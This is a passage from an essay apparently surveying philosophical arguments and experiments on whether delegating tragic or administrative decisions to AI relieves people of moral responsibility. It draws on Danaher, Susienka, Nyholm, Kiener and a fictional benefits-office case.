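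The doctor gets this relief only if people don't try to fill the responsibility gap. If relatives and lawyers still hold her responsible for the death, she bears the same burden as before, even though she didn't make the choice. Danaher cares most about responsibility before the event. The doctor has to be able to say that deciding between the patients isn't her job, and everyone else has to accept this. It is then illegitimate to blame her afterwards, because she had no duty to decide.

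Danaher limits the argument to some tragic choices. He thinks people should delegate these when they are confident that the system is reliable and engages with the moral trade-offs, but should keep enough decisions for themselves to stay in practice. The argument would not apply to a machine that could suffer. He also grants that some designs make a tragic choice harder to bear.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, reviewing the paper for Jotwell, thinks that similar arguments could cover drone operators and people who review police body-camera footage, if the software does the job equally well. But she expects to keep arguing for closing accountability gaps. The examples of moderators and footage reviewers are weaker, because much of the harm comes from what these people have to watch. Software could spare them the images while the company remained answerable for every post it removed. Deciding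 who gets a ventilator is a better test, because the pain comes from making the choice.

### Danaher's replies to his critics

Danaher considers four criticisms, and his replies are uneven.

If the aim is to spare the doctor a tragic choice, tossing a coin might be enough. Legal scholars have defended lotteries for cases where the interests on each side seem equally weighty and time is short, and three sailors on a sinking raft might reasonably draw lots. Danaher replies that machines can run large lotteries efficiently, and that many tragic choices, such as dividing a budget among hospitals, call for weighing rather than chance. That is a fair answer, but it creates a problem for him. People have to supply the weights the machine uses, or pick the data from which it learns them, and in doing so they make part of the tragic choice. A lottery leaves much less for anyone to decide, and a hospital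 can run one without any AI.

Another criticism is that choosing to delegate is itself a choice. Ezio Di Nucci argues that a hospital's managers lose no responsibility when they let a machine allocate money between treatments. They would have been responsible if they had made the allocation themselves, so why should outsourcing it change that? Danaher gives three answers:

- There is a causal and moral distance between delegating and choosing, so a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the choice that follows is not.
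- Anyone who appreciates how tragic the choice was should be slow to blame the managers for delegating it.
- Nobody should have been responsible for the outcome of a tragic choice to begin with, so Di Nucci is wrong to assume that there was a full share of responsibility to retain.

The point about distance relies on comparing the machine to an arbitrator, and the two aren't similar enough. When the farmers hand over their dispute, a person who can give reasons takes responsibility for it, whereas a machine takes none. The claim that nobody should have been responsible is stronger, but if it is unfair to blame anyone for a tragic choice, then a doctor who makes one herself is already innocent and doesn't need a machine to relieve her of blame. Danaher replies that our habits of blame are so strong that machines could be the "disruptive force" that breaks them. On that view, the machine helps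 correct a mistaken practice, which is a more modest role than removing responsibility.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that people can be answerable without being at fault, using Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The hospital's managers might likewise owe the family an explanation although they deserve no punishment.

This matters for the charge of agency laundering, which Danaher takes from Rubel and colleagues. One of their cases is Facebook, which cited the complexity of its algorithms when it denied past responsibility for antisemitic advertising. Danaher replies that if a choice is truly tragic, there is nothing of equivalent value to launder. For other cases, he wants open discussion before anyone delegates, and insurance funds to compensate people who suffer unexpected harm. This is the least convincing of his four replies.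 Rubel and colleagues object mainly to people who fail to give an account of what they did. A bereaved family can want that account even when there was no right answer, and compensation doesn't provide it.

The last criticism is that machines make tragic choices more obvious, because someone has to write the trade-offs down. Danaher's example is COMPAS, a risk score that several US states used in decisions on bail and parole. Journalists found that it wrongly labelled black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones, and later research showed that a score generally can't satisfy every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

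Software can be equally accurate in two districts by some measures and still wrongly accuse honest families more often in one of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a benefits office checks 100 families in each district, and is overpaying 50 in the north and 20 in the south. In both districts, its software catches 80% of the overpaid families, and 80% of the families it flags really are overpaid. In the north it flags 50 families, including 10 of the 50 honest ones. In the south it flags 20, including 4 of the 80 honest ones. An honest family therefore has a 20% chance of being falsely accused in the north and a 5% chance in the south. Unless the office finds a perfect test, it can't make those chances equal without giving up either the equal catch rate or the equal share of correct flags. An official who once made such compromises by instinct now has to put a number on them.

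Danaher accepts much of this, but he answers that engineers can also build systems that combine many considerations without revealing how they weigh them, and that this opacity is sometimes an advantage in tragic choices. He also wants people to be confident that the system engages with the moral trade-offs, which seems difficult if nobody can tell how it makes them. People could perhaps test its decisions on thousands of past cases and keep the weights from the doctor at the bedside. Even then, secrecy may not comfort the people affected by the decision. In the first of Botti and colleagues' experiments, students whose doctors withdrew treatment without mentioning the alternative felt about as bad as those who had to choose, at 7.53 out of 9.

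Danaher ends by acknowledging a "meta-tragedy". Each way of coping with tragic choices sacrifices something, so picking one is itself a tragic choice. A society that favours delegation will still feel drawn to taking responsibility.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka thinks the doctor's relief is a sign that something has gone wrong. Her argument starts from recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect people are owed simply because they are human moral agents. She thinks that a person who faces life in prison, or who can't get insurance to cover a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from someone who appreciates what it will do to that person's life. A doctor who only reports a system's output hasn't borne the moral weight of the decision, because that requires making the decision one's own with that awareness and facing its consequences.

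Susienka argues that an AI system can't see a defendant as an individual on the judge's behalf, because it has no self-consciousness, doesn't share human vulnerability, and draws its conclusions from patterns in data about other people. A defendant sentenced on that basis is judged by information about people who resemble him in a few respects. Giving everybody the same impartial AI judge wouldn't help, in her view, because treating people alike is not the same as seeing any of them as individuals.

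Susienka thinks that people who outsource decisions may also lose the habit of questioning the rules they apply. A judge who must impose a punishment in person has to consider whether the law behind it is just, and may conclude that it isn't, but someone who passes on a machine's sentence has less reason to ask. She draws on John Dewey, who thought that democracies decay when people lose a sense of "effective responsibility" for their society. Having a human sign off on the machine's decisions doesn't satisfy her, because she expects the people who sign to rarely overrule the machine and to feel remote from those affected.

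A defender of Danaher could start with Susienka's concessions. She says her cases are not time-sensitive the way decisions about weapons and vehicles often are. Choosing who gets a ventilator is very time-sensitive. She also allows that AI might sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that someone from a group that courts have treated unfairly might prefer an AI judge. She wants public deliberation to set the limits on using AI, and Danaher also asks for open discussion before anyone delegates a decision. The two could conceivably agree about delegating ventilator decisions to AI while disagreeing about decisions involving prison.

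The defender could also distinguish attention from guilt. The patient who won't get the ventilator needs a doctor who sits with him, tells him the truth and treats his breathlessness, but her sleepless nights next month won't help him. This is a good reply about guilt, but it doesn't settle whether the doctor should have to decide. Danaher wants to free her from that duty, while Susienka thinks deciding is part of what a doctor owes her patient.

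On that point her argument seems stronger for judges than for triage. A judge has one defendant and can give him her full consideration. The doctor has the same duty of care to both patients, so that duty doesn't determine whom she should save. However attentively she decides, she will be ranking two people who trusted her equally. A lottery might show them more respect. Danaher agrees that outsourcing decisions can make a person's moral agency waste away. Neither has evidence of how much delegation that takes, and a doctor who gives up one kind of decision during an emergency still makes many others.

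### Who gets to call a choice tragic?

Danaher defends relief from responsibility only for tragic choices, so someone has to decide which choices are tragic. He wants people to ask openly, before they delegate, "Does it really involve a tragic choice?" But he also believes that tragic choices are probably endemic to most people's lives in most contexts, and that decisions about scarce public resources always involve competing values. An official who wants to delegate can therefore nearly always find a conflict of values to justify it. She may sincerely believe that the choice is tragic, just as people raise their opinion of an AI when they want to delegate to it.

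Denying the tragedy can be comforting too. In another experiment by Botti and colleagues, the doctors told some of the students that they thought withdrawing treatment was the only option. Among these students, those who chose felt no worse than those whose doctors chose. The choosers' average fell from 7.42 to 6.81, while the others' rose from 6.40 to 6.89. So whoever describes the choice has some power over how people feel about making it. A department could tell its staff that their dilemmas are impossible, or that a high score leaves them no alternative, and either message might comfort them.

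The machine is unlikely to settle the question. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options, which no common scale can rank. Such an agent would not detect that it had reached a tragic choice.

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that engineers should build AI that learns to recognise hard choices and present them to people (Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang*, 2026). In *Human in the Loop!*, she welcomes machine help even for distributing healthcare resources. But when two options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal, she thinks that forcing a ranking distorts the values involved. In her view, people should instead commit themselves to one option, which gives them a new reason to favour it.

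This is nearly the reverse of Danaher's proposal, since the machine would decide the easy cases and people would decide the hard ones. Commitment makes sense for someone choosing a career, but it is less attractive for a doctor choosing between patients. If she committed herself to the 50-year-old, the other patient's family would see her as merely partial.

A more practical approach is to have someone who would not enjoy the comfort decide whether the label applies, and to ask what would resolve the conflict.

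| Choice | What conflicts | Would more information settle it? | Could anyone remove the conflict? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A doctor has one ventilator and two patients | Her duties to each patient | Sometimes, if one of them is very unlikely to survive | Not that night |
| A manager sets the score that triggers a review | Public money and the burden on honest families | Only partly | Partly, by hiring more staff |
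| A caseworker decides whether to stop a family's payments | Very little, once she knows why the income has gaps | Probably, with a telephone call | Yes, by waiting |

The ventilator case passes this test when both patients have a reasonable chance of surviving. A hospital could have a group settle the rule before any shortage, and the group should include people who stand to lose by it, such as older patients, as well as the doctors it would relieve. Calling the bedside choice tragic would not excuse managers who had turned down more ventilators the year before to save money. They would have to answer for the shortage even though the doctor did nothing wrong.

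The caseworker fails the test, because she could have found out why the mother's income had gaps, and discomfort might have made her try. The manager more plausibly faced a tragic choice, since any threshold would either burden some honest families or let some overpayments through. The two-district example also shows that even a careful manager can't be fair in every sense. But part of the manager's conflict came from having too few staff to read the files, and the department could have changed that.

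One argument might support relieving the caseworker of responsibility even when the choice isn't tragic. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) imagine a government that can have either officials or an AI system decide who receives financial aid. Both are equally accurate, and both sometimes refuse people who are entitled to the money. In their example, these refusals are plain wrongs. If officials make the decisions, a person is responsible for each wrong, and Mainz et al. think this is bad for that person even if nobody ever finds out. They compare it to a parent whose daughter has been in a fight. The parent would hope that she hadn't wrongfully started it, even if the truth could never come out. They conclude that the government has some reason to prefer the AI system, though other reasons may outweigh it.

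This would help the caseworker only if the department removed her from the decision entirely, because she can still be responsible for each stop she approves. It also assumes that she makes as many mistakes as the software, which would be less likely if she phoned the families. The mother gains nothing from the change, since she loses the same money and has one fewer person to ask about it.

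## The view that no responsibility is lost

Mainz, Munch and Bjerring's argument for the AI system works only if nobody is responsible when software wrongly refuses someone money. Many philosophers think somebody nearly always is. Some hold the people who built, bought or supervised the software responsible, while others assign part of the responsibility to the group that people and machine form together. If either camp is right, sharing a decision with software can't eliminate responsibility, whatever the caseworker feels.

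### Tracing the harm to a person

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard (2020) denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He opposes both the pessimists who want to cut back or halt AI because of such gaps and the optimists who hope to bridge them. Danaher summarises the argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm a machine does to a human being, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then there was never anyone it would have been right to blame, so the demand for a culprit was a mistake and no responsibility is missing.

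The claim about untraceable harm doesn't resolve Matthias and Sparrow's complaint, which is precisely that nobody is a fitting target. A woman whose house burns down after a lightning strike has no reason to expect a culprit, but the mother in the benefits case lost her money because an office had set out to decide whether she should have it. Tigard gives her a good reason not to pick a scapegoat, but she can still reasonably object to an office making such decisions in a way that leaves nobody to answer for them.

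Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in responsibility gaps for an example. By his definition, a gap exists when a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for something it does. He imagines an engineer who designs, builds and operates a self-driving vehicle alone. Once she sends it out, she can't control it or predict what it will do, and she has made no effort to find out what might go wrong. It injures some bystanders. Few people would excuse her on the grounds that the vehicle drove itself, and even fewer would if she had known that the risk was high or had wanted to hurt someone.

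So a gap could arise only where everyone took due care and meant no harm. But people who take due care with an ordinary machine are usually blameless too. For the machine's autonomy to create the gap, some conduct must be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but blameless with an autonomous one. Königs says nobody has described such conduct, though he doesn't rule it out.

One reply is that Königs has chosen the wrong comparison. If an official stops a family's money without checking an obvious gap in the records, she is to blame. If well-tested software does the same thing, perhaps nobody is, because the harm no longer requires anyone to be negligent. Königs discusses a definition along these lines, by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, and objects that whether a human would have been responsible depends on details the definition leaves out. That's true, but for a benefits office the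 details are easy to supply. Königs also has his engineer work alone to set aside the problem of many hands, which a benefits office can't do.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter from Cambridge University Press, accepts that responsibility requires causation, knowledge and free choice. It rejects a further condition, which it attributes to Matthias and Sparrow, that the person must still have control once things are under way. Its counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control during the seizure, but knew that one was possible, weighed that against the wish to drive, and got into the car anyway. An army officer who arms a child soldier is in a similar position if the child kills civilians.

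Likewise, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon can't say whom it will kill by mistake, but knows that it may kill civilians. The manager in the benefits office couldn't have named the mother, but knew that a threshold of 80 would catch some honest families. The chapter concedes that if nobody could have foreseen a harm, there may be a gap.

It also distinguishes cases with no culprit from cases where nobody can find the culprit. If you step in chewing gum, whoever dropped it is to blame but is long gone. The problem of many hands also involves real culprits, as it did when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A dark area in a blended decision is usually of this kind. An investigator with access to the files and emails could probably work out much of what the caseworker, the manager and the supervisor each judged. Until someone investigates,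 however, the mother is no better off than if there were nobody to find.

Königs and the Cambridge chapter add that a real gap would matter less than people fear. Sparrow thinks that killing enemies disrespects them when nobody can be responsible for their deaths. Königs answers that a government can show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the dead and, most of all, using whatever weapon spares the most civilians. The chapter makes a similar point about funerals. These are reasonable replies about the dead, but they don't give the mother, who is alive, the explanation she wants for why her money stopped.

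### Supervisors and a car crash

In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. That May, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode collided with a truck that its sensors had missed, killing the man inside the car. Tesla expressed sympathy but insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, thinks both ways of assigning responsibility can make sense, because different people may be supervising the car.

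Nyholm accepts that an automated car is a kind of agent. It pursues a destination, follows traffic rules and defers to people who can stop it or change its software. But it can't discuss the reasons for what it did, or defend or alter its conduct in response to criticism, so it isn't a responsible agent. He compares it to a small child who rakes leaves because a parent asked. The child does most of the work, but the parent set the task and is watching, so the two are doing it together with the parent in charge. If an adult takes a child along to rob a bank, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the gun.

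The supervision model requires the machine to act for other people's goals and under their authority. Unpredictable behaviour alone doesn't end that relationship. Someone who chooses to use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, for example, is responsible for the harm it does. The model wouldn't apply to a military robot that appeared on a battlefield out of nowhere, and Nyholm grants that real gaps in responsibility could open if people lost control of advanced robots.

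Cases where several people supervise the same car are harder. The traveller chooses where to go, while the manufacturer decides how the car drives there. Nyholm doesn't say how to divide responsibility between them, but he suggests questions to ask, which a later crash illustrates. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. *A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency in Human–AI Teams* (Parks, 2025) recounts what federal investigators found. The software detected the woman six seconds before impact but reclassified her several times. By design, it suppressed emergency braking unless the safety driver intervened, and the safety driver wasn't paying enough attention.

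| Nyholm's question | The safety driver | Uber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who was supervising the car? | Yes, on that journey | Yes, across the test programme |
| Who could stop it? | Yes, by braking | Not in those six seconds, but earlier it could have let the software brake |
| Whose preferences about driving did it follow? | Not the driver's | Uber's, including its wish to avoid braking for false alarms |
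| Who was better placed to watch it on the road? | The driver, if looking | Uber, over many journeys |
| Who understood broadly how it worked? | Perhaps in outline | Yes |

The driver looks responsible for failing to watch the road, and Uber for building a car that depended on someone watching it. The investigators also concluded that Uber's "inadequate safety culture" contributed to the death. Nyholm would add questions about ownership and about each person's role, which don't always depend on direct control. He doesn't say how to weigh the answers, so his model can't be used to determine who was more responsible. But someone using it can blame the driver, who was in the position where a moral crumple zone would form, without acquitting Uber.

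### Responsibility doesn't have to add up to 100%

People often assume that if Uber bears more of the responsibility, the driver must bear less. This treats responsibility as a fixed sum, so that each person's share shrinks as more people are responsible.

Suppose that a caseworker, her supervisor and a payments officer all have to approve every stop, and any of them can prevent it by refusing. All three notice the unexplained gaps in the mother's income and have time to telephone her, but all three approve. If responsibility were a fixed amount, each would have a third of it. The department could then make its staff almost blameless by requiring more signatures. With a hundred, each official would have 1% of the responsibility, although any one of them could still have saved the family's money by refusing.

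Kiener rejects this, following Michael Zimmerman, who says that responsibility can't be divided into shares. A person can be fully responsible without being solely responsible, and another person's wrongdoing is not an excuse. Kiener also uses Kaiserman's principle that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relation between them. If the caseworker were the only one to sign, and did so knowing about the gaps, she would be responsible for the stop. Adding two colleagues who do the same doesn't change what she knew, what she could have done or what she owed the family.

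"Fully" may be too strong, depending on what causation is. The stop needed all three approvals, much as the victim in Kiener's example of two assassins dies only if both bullets hit. If causing something means making a difference to whether it happens, each assassin fully caused the death, because the victim would have lived if either had missed. If it means transferring energy, each caused it only in part. The first account fits officials better, since a signature transfers almost no energy. Even if the caseworker's contribution was partial, her colleagues' guilt doesn't make it partial. She would have contributed exactly as much if a computer fault had entered the supervisor's approval.

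Kiener adds that being answerable, in the sense of owing an explanation, doesn't come in degrees. Someone who contributed very little may have a weaker duty to explain, and the family might reasonably ask someone else first. But everyone who helped cause the harm and had a duty to guard against it still owes an explanation.

Working with others can change how responsible the caseworker is by changing the facts about her. If she had good reason to believe that the payments officer telephoned every family, she knew less about the danger and deserves less blame. Working with software can have the same effect. The Cambridge chapter describes a soldier who orders a semi-autonomous drone to fire at a man it has misidentified because of a manufacturing fault. Most people would probably hold him less responsible than if he had shot the wrong man with a pistol. The drone's false information reduces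 his responsibility, even if the drone bears none itself.

So the caseworker can't excuse herself just by pointing out that software took part. She needs to explain how the software affected her knowledge or her freedom. She might have a good excuse if the department told her that the score already allowed for irregular shifts, but a score of 87 doesn't excuse her by itself.

The fixed-sum mistake probably comes naturally because compensation does divide a fixed sum. If the mother lost $1,800 and three officials repay her equally, each pays $600. With a fourth, each would pay $450. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, which is based on changes in probability, can mislead in a similar way. By that measure, the caseworker is less responsible the more automatically she approves stops, even though her power to refuse hasn't changed.

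### Responsibility in the group

Other philosophers think that tracing everything to individual people leaves something out.

Strasser (2021), in *Distributed responsibility in human–machine interactions*, argues that some machines could deserve a share of moral responsibility. A machine would need to anticipate its human partner's actions and their consequences, and both partners would need to be able to intervene. The machine would also have to be a moral agent in a minimal sense, which on her view doesn't require consciousness or emotions. In her example, a driving instructor foresees more than the learner and can take over, so the instructor bears more of the responsibility. Strasser suspects that we would have the same grounds for holding an equally capable assistance system responsible if it replaced the instructor. This puts the machine in a role closer to the adult's than to the child's,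 where Nyholm places it.

This would apply to few blended decisions today. Strasser classes systems that only give advice as tools. Only the users and makers of Google Maps can be morally responsible for a wrong turn, even if people blame the app, because the users chose to follow it and it couldn't stop them. A score of 87 is advice of this kind. She also excludes machines that people only have to start, because then there is no interaction. Her account fits best where software stops payments by itself at midnight unless the caseworker objects.

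Even there, it is unclear what blaming the software would achieve, since nobody can punish it. Strasser raises this objection herself and suggests liability insurance as a temporary solution, but people would have to pay the premiums. She also suggests that when the human's responsibility falls, the machine's share might rise to compensate. But elsewhere she doubts that responsibility can be divided like a pizza, and if it can't, excusing a person leaves no share to transfer to the machine.

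In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares machines to companies, courts and states. He defines an intentional agent as something that has something like beliefs about how things are, something like goals, and the ability to act on both. A firm meets these conditions. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that pursue profit, and List thinks that if no other explanation works as well, we have a provisional reason to believe the agency is real. He counts some AI systems as agents too, but not a crowd of pedestrians or simpler AI systems, which he regards as advanced tools.

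Responsibility requires moral agency, not just intentional agency. List thinks regulators should let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if an arrangement transfers liability to someone else. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, replies that requiring moral AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He also thinks transferring liability fills a gap only by applying rules about group responsibility that we already have reason to accept. If so, List's second option needs no new theory of machines.

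In the benefits office case, the comparison with companies is more useful when applied to the department than to its software. List (2019) argues in *Group Responsibility* that an organised group can be responsible over and above its members, and that this may avoid gaps where individual responsibility falls short. The department chose the records, bought the software and decided how many staff to employ. It can be responsible for those choices even if its scoring program is no more an agent than a calculator is.

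Storrs-Fox, in *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, considers organisations whose members include AI agents. He begins with the infected blood scandal, in which Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known risk. Many people made mistakes, but some contributed little, understood little or were under pressure, and Storrs-Fox thinks only the state as a whole was fully culpable. An organisation can be culpable because its members have some grasp of right and wrong. A dog that dirties the carpet has no such grasp, and many philosophers think current AI systems don't either.

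On this account, the AI agents need goals and the ability to act on them, but not moral understanding, which the people in the organisation can supply. Storrs-Fox requires that the organisation was able to apply its moral understanding to the particular act, which means that people must play an appropriate part in bringing the act about. Otherwise the organisation may escape blame, however bad the act is. We can't always blame the human members as a separate group either, because they may have no shared goals outside the organisation, just as a company's left-handed employees have none. He leaves open which roles people must fill. This matters a great deal for an automated benefits office, where it's unclear whether a manager who set a threshold last spring is playing an appropriate part when the system stops payments tonight.

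Parks's account requires the least of the machine. He draws on the ethics of care, which starts from people's dependence on one another, and he accepts that agency can be spread across people and software. But he holds that whenever a decision affects someone's life, there must be a person or institution who can explain it, apologise and make amends. The machine doesn't have to be a moral agent, but it should support human attention and keep records that let others reconstruct what happened. His test is to imagine removing the machine and ask whether people could still care for the person affected, even if more slowly or less precisely. The benefits office passes in principle because the caseworker could still read the file and telephone people, but it may fail in practice once she has stopped telephoning anybody.

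### Too much blame and too little

Philosophers who insist on tracing every harm to a person may blame someone who doesn't deserve it. The Cambridge chapter names the occupant of a self-driving car as an obvious candidate for punishment when the car hits a cyclist. Nyholm reports Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's objection that it's unfair to expect occupants to stay alert for accidents that will be so rare. They also argue that everybody who uses these cars imposes the same risk, so punishing only the person whose car hits somebody would punish bad luck. They would have all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance, but Nyholm notes that many victims would not find that enough.

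The chapter challenges its critics to name a relevant difference between the occupant and the driver with epilepsy. One such difference is that the driver adds an unusual danger to the road, whereas the occupant reduces the danger if an automated car is safer than a human driver. The occupant may then be open to punishment for making the better choice.

Something similar can happen in an office. With ninety seconds per file, the caseworker would have had little chance to act on her knowledge that scores are sometimes wrong, even if one could say that she accepted the risk because she knew of it. It is fair to say that she should have known a particular score was wrong only if she had a way of finding out. Without that limit, the manager who set the pace could blame the caseworker who had to keep up with it.

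Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, argue that limits on knowledge and control are not special to AI, because cognitive science research shows that people have similar trouble knowing and controlling what they do. This makes opaque software a weaker excuse, since we hold people responsible even though their own minds are partly opaque to them. It might equally suggest that we are generally too confident in blaming people. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, treat the responsibility gap as a set of separate problems, so dismissing the caseworker might supply a culprit but leave the other problems unsolved.

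Kiener's notion of answerability avoids some of this unfairness, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving blame. The caseworker could tell the mother what she saw in the file and why she approved the stop, and the mother could accept that she had no real chance to do better. But Kiener thinks harms involving AI usually leave too many people answerable, and that the practical difficulty is dealing with them all. In the benefits office, at least four people are answerable: the manager, the caseworker, the supervisor and whoever chose the records. If each gives the mother a truthful account of one small step, she may still not learn why she lost her money.

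Assigning responsibility to the group can supply the excuse it was meant to remove. "We failed collectively" is sometimes the most accurate thing an organisation can admit, but it also lets people avoid discussing their own part. If staff come to regard the software as a teammate who shares the guilt, the group becomes an ethics sink. Punishing the group is also awkward, because a fine on the benefits department might come out of the budget that pays for caseworkers. Storrs-Fox's condition could give a department a reason to take people out of its decisions, because an organisation whose staff play no part in an act may not be culpable for it. He concludes instead that regulators should make sure people are in the right places, but his theory alone won't stop a department from removing them to avoid blame.

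Blaming the group excuses its members only if there is a fixed amount of responsibility to divide. Otherwise the department can be fully responsible for how it designed the system, and the caseworker can also be responsible for approving a stop that she had reason to doubt. Defenders of group responsibility sometimes mistakenly assume a fixed amount too. Storrs-Fox, for example, asks whether there is more responsibility to assign when the individuals' shares fall short of how appalling the harm was. But many small faults can cause a terrible outcome without leaving any responsibility unassigned. The better argument for blaming the department is that it did something wrong that no individual did, such as running a system for years that gave nobody time to check.

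None of this shows how the people involved will behave. Königs argues that responsibility gaps wouldn't encourage carelessness, because it would still be just to blame careless people, punish them and make them pay. He says he means the penalties people may justly face, which can differ from those they actually face. A caseworker who never expects anyone to ask about the stop has little reason to fear blame, even if she deserves it.

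She may also make the fixed-sum mistake about herself. In the earlier model, she stayed to telephone the mother unless her felt responsibility fell below 0.6. Suppose all three officials have the same preferences and each assumes that a third of the responsibility is theirs. A third is below 0.6, so they all approve the stop and go home without telephoning, even though each could be fully responsible for what happens to the family.

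## Do people feel less responsible?

An experiment at the University of Jena had nearly the same structure as the fictional case of the three officials who each take a third of the responsibility. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had 399 people, most of them students, play a dictator game. The dictator could split the money evenly, at €10 each, or take €12 and leave the recipient €2. Some dictators decided alone. Others shared the decision with a second dictator, who stood to receive the same amount, and the uneven split took effect only if both chose it. Either dictator could therefore guarantee a fair result, as each of the three officials could.

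For another group, a computer cast the second dictator's vote, but a person still collected the second dictator's money. The computer chose the uneven split as often as human dictators had in an earlier session, and participants knew this. Different expectations about how often the partner would choose the uneven split are therefore unlikely to explain any difference between the groups.

Before they learned the result, the dictators rated their responsibility for it from 0 to 100. Those who decided alone rated themselves 14 points higher than those with a human partner. Those with a computer partner rated themselves about 2 points lower than those with a human one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either kind of partner seemed to make dictators feel less responsible, although Kirchkamp and Strobel had expected the computer to have less effect because it has no free will and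 can't suffer from blame. With only about 60 active dictators in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference between the two kinds of partner.

If responsibility isn't a fixed amount to be shared out, much of this relief was a mistake, since a dictator with a partner could still ensure the even split. Some of the relief may have been reasonable, because a dictator who chose the uneven split with a partner knew only that it might happen, while one who chose it alone knew that it would.

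An earlier conference version, *Sharing responsibility with a machine* (Strobel and Kirchkamp, 2017), reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility", while the 2018 abstract reports none. The 2018 figures do show one clear difference between human and computer partners, which may be the effect reported earlier. Dictators felt 19 points more responsible for the second dictator's pay when a computer was voting, which makes sense because the second dictator then had no say.

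The Jena computer was also easy to understand, unlike the caseworker's software. Kirchkamp and Strobel deliberately left out the unpredictability of a complex system, so their result may not apply to a score that nobody can explain.

### Handing over a donation

Participants in Jena could not choose whether to have a partner. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave people that choice in two experiments with a total of 5,639 participants. Participants decided which of two charities, both ranked among the best by the evaluator GiveWell, would receive a donation. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation and buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants had 20 seconds to intervene and send $7 to Helen Keller International instead, which would provide vitamin A for seven children. When the stakes were real, the researchers carried out the choices of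 one participant in ten. Participants' own pay did not depend on the choice, so they had no financial reason to delegate it.

Before choosing, some participants could pass the decision to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would copy. The rest could pass it to an AI they learned nothing about. Those who delegated would never find out where the money went.

In Study 1, which had 800 participants, 17% of those offered an AI delegated to it, compared with 6.75% of those offered a person. In Study 2, which used broader samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.32% to the person. This is surprising because in many earlier studies people said they didn't want machines to make moral decisions. Kirchkamp and Strobel describe an experiment by Gogoll and Uhl in which 73% of participants delegated a decision to a person and 27% to an algorithm that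 reproduced human behaviour. That experiment was a decade older, and its participants had the two options side by side.

People may have delegated less often to a stranger than to an AI simply because they didn't want to burden the stranger. Hüholt and Szech tested this with another 592 Americans. When the researchers made it clear that the stranger had already decided and wouldn't have to do anything more, 11.6% delegated to the stranger, compared with 11% without that assurance. Delegation to the AI was still higher, at 18.6%.

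The reasons people gave count against the idea that they were mainly trying to escape responsibility. In Study 1, 19.12% of those who delegated to the AI wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility, compared with 44.44% of those who delegated to a person. But far fewer people delegated to a person, so the numbers giving this reason were similar, at about 13 and 12. More people chose the AI largely because about 30 of them wrote that it would make a better decision, a reason that only one person gave for delegating to a human.

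People may not admit, or even know, that they want to avoid responsibility. When participants in Study 2 picked their reasons from a list, they chose handing over responsibility more often if the donation was hypothetical, perhaps because that made it easier to admit. There was still no significant difference between AI and human delegates. Hüholt and Szech cite interviews by Freisinger and Schneider about a fictional layoff, in which relief from responsibility was the main reason for delegating to AI. So people do have this motive, but they don't consistently connect it with machines more than with other people.

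### What real stakes changed

Study 2 included hypothetical donations to test whether people delegate more when they have more responsibility to get rid of. Delegation to an AI rose from 25.92% when the donation was hypothetical to 29.74% when it was real, but delegation to a stranger fell from 20.67% to 15.93%. Hüholt and Szech had not expected that fall. They suggest that people facing a real decision may feel that if a human is going to make it, it should be them, while an AI seems to offer a different way of deciding. The fall was slightly larger than the rise, so people's reluctance to delegate to a stranger accounts for at least as much of the pattern as any greater willingness to use the AI.

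People who found the choice very difficult delegated much more often than people who found it very easy (41% versus 16.8% in Study 2). They evidently didn't delegate out of indifference, and Danaher would probably see them as trying to escape a tragic choice.

After deciding, participants used a 5-point scale to rate how responsible they wanted to be, how responsible they felt, and whether they had a moral obligation to make the decision. On these questions taken together, people who delegated to a person scored 0.76 points lower than people who kept the decision. The gap was 0.24 points wider for people who delegated to the AI, or 0.19 points wider on felt responsibility alone. The averages implied by Hüholt and Szech's regression are weaker evidence that a machine brings extra comfort than these gaps suggest.

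| Delegate on offer | Average among people who kept the decision | Average among people who delegated | Average for everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A person | 3.97 | 3.21 | 3.83 |
| An AI | 4.13 | 3.13 | 3.85 |

People who delegated to the AI rated themselves only 0.08 points less responsible than people who delegated to a person. Most of the extra gap comes from the people who kept the decision, who rated themselves as more responsible when the alternative was an AI. That could happen without anybody's feelings changing. If some people who never felt very responsible were willing to delegate to an AI but not to a person, those who still kept the decision would feel more responsible on average.

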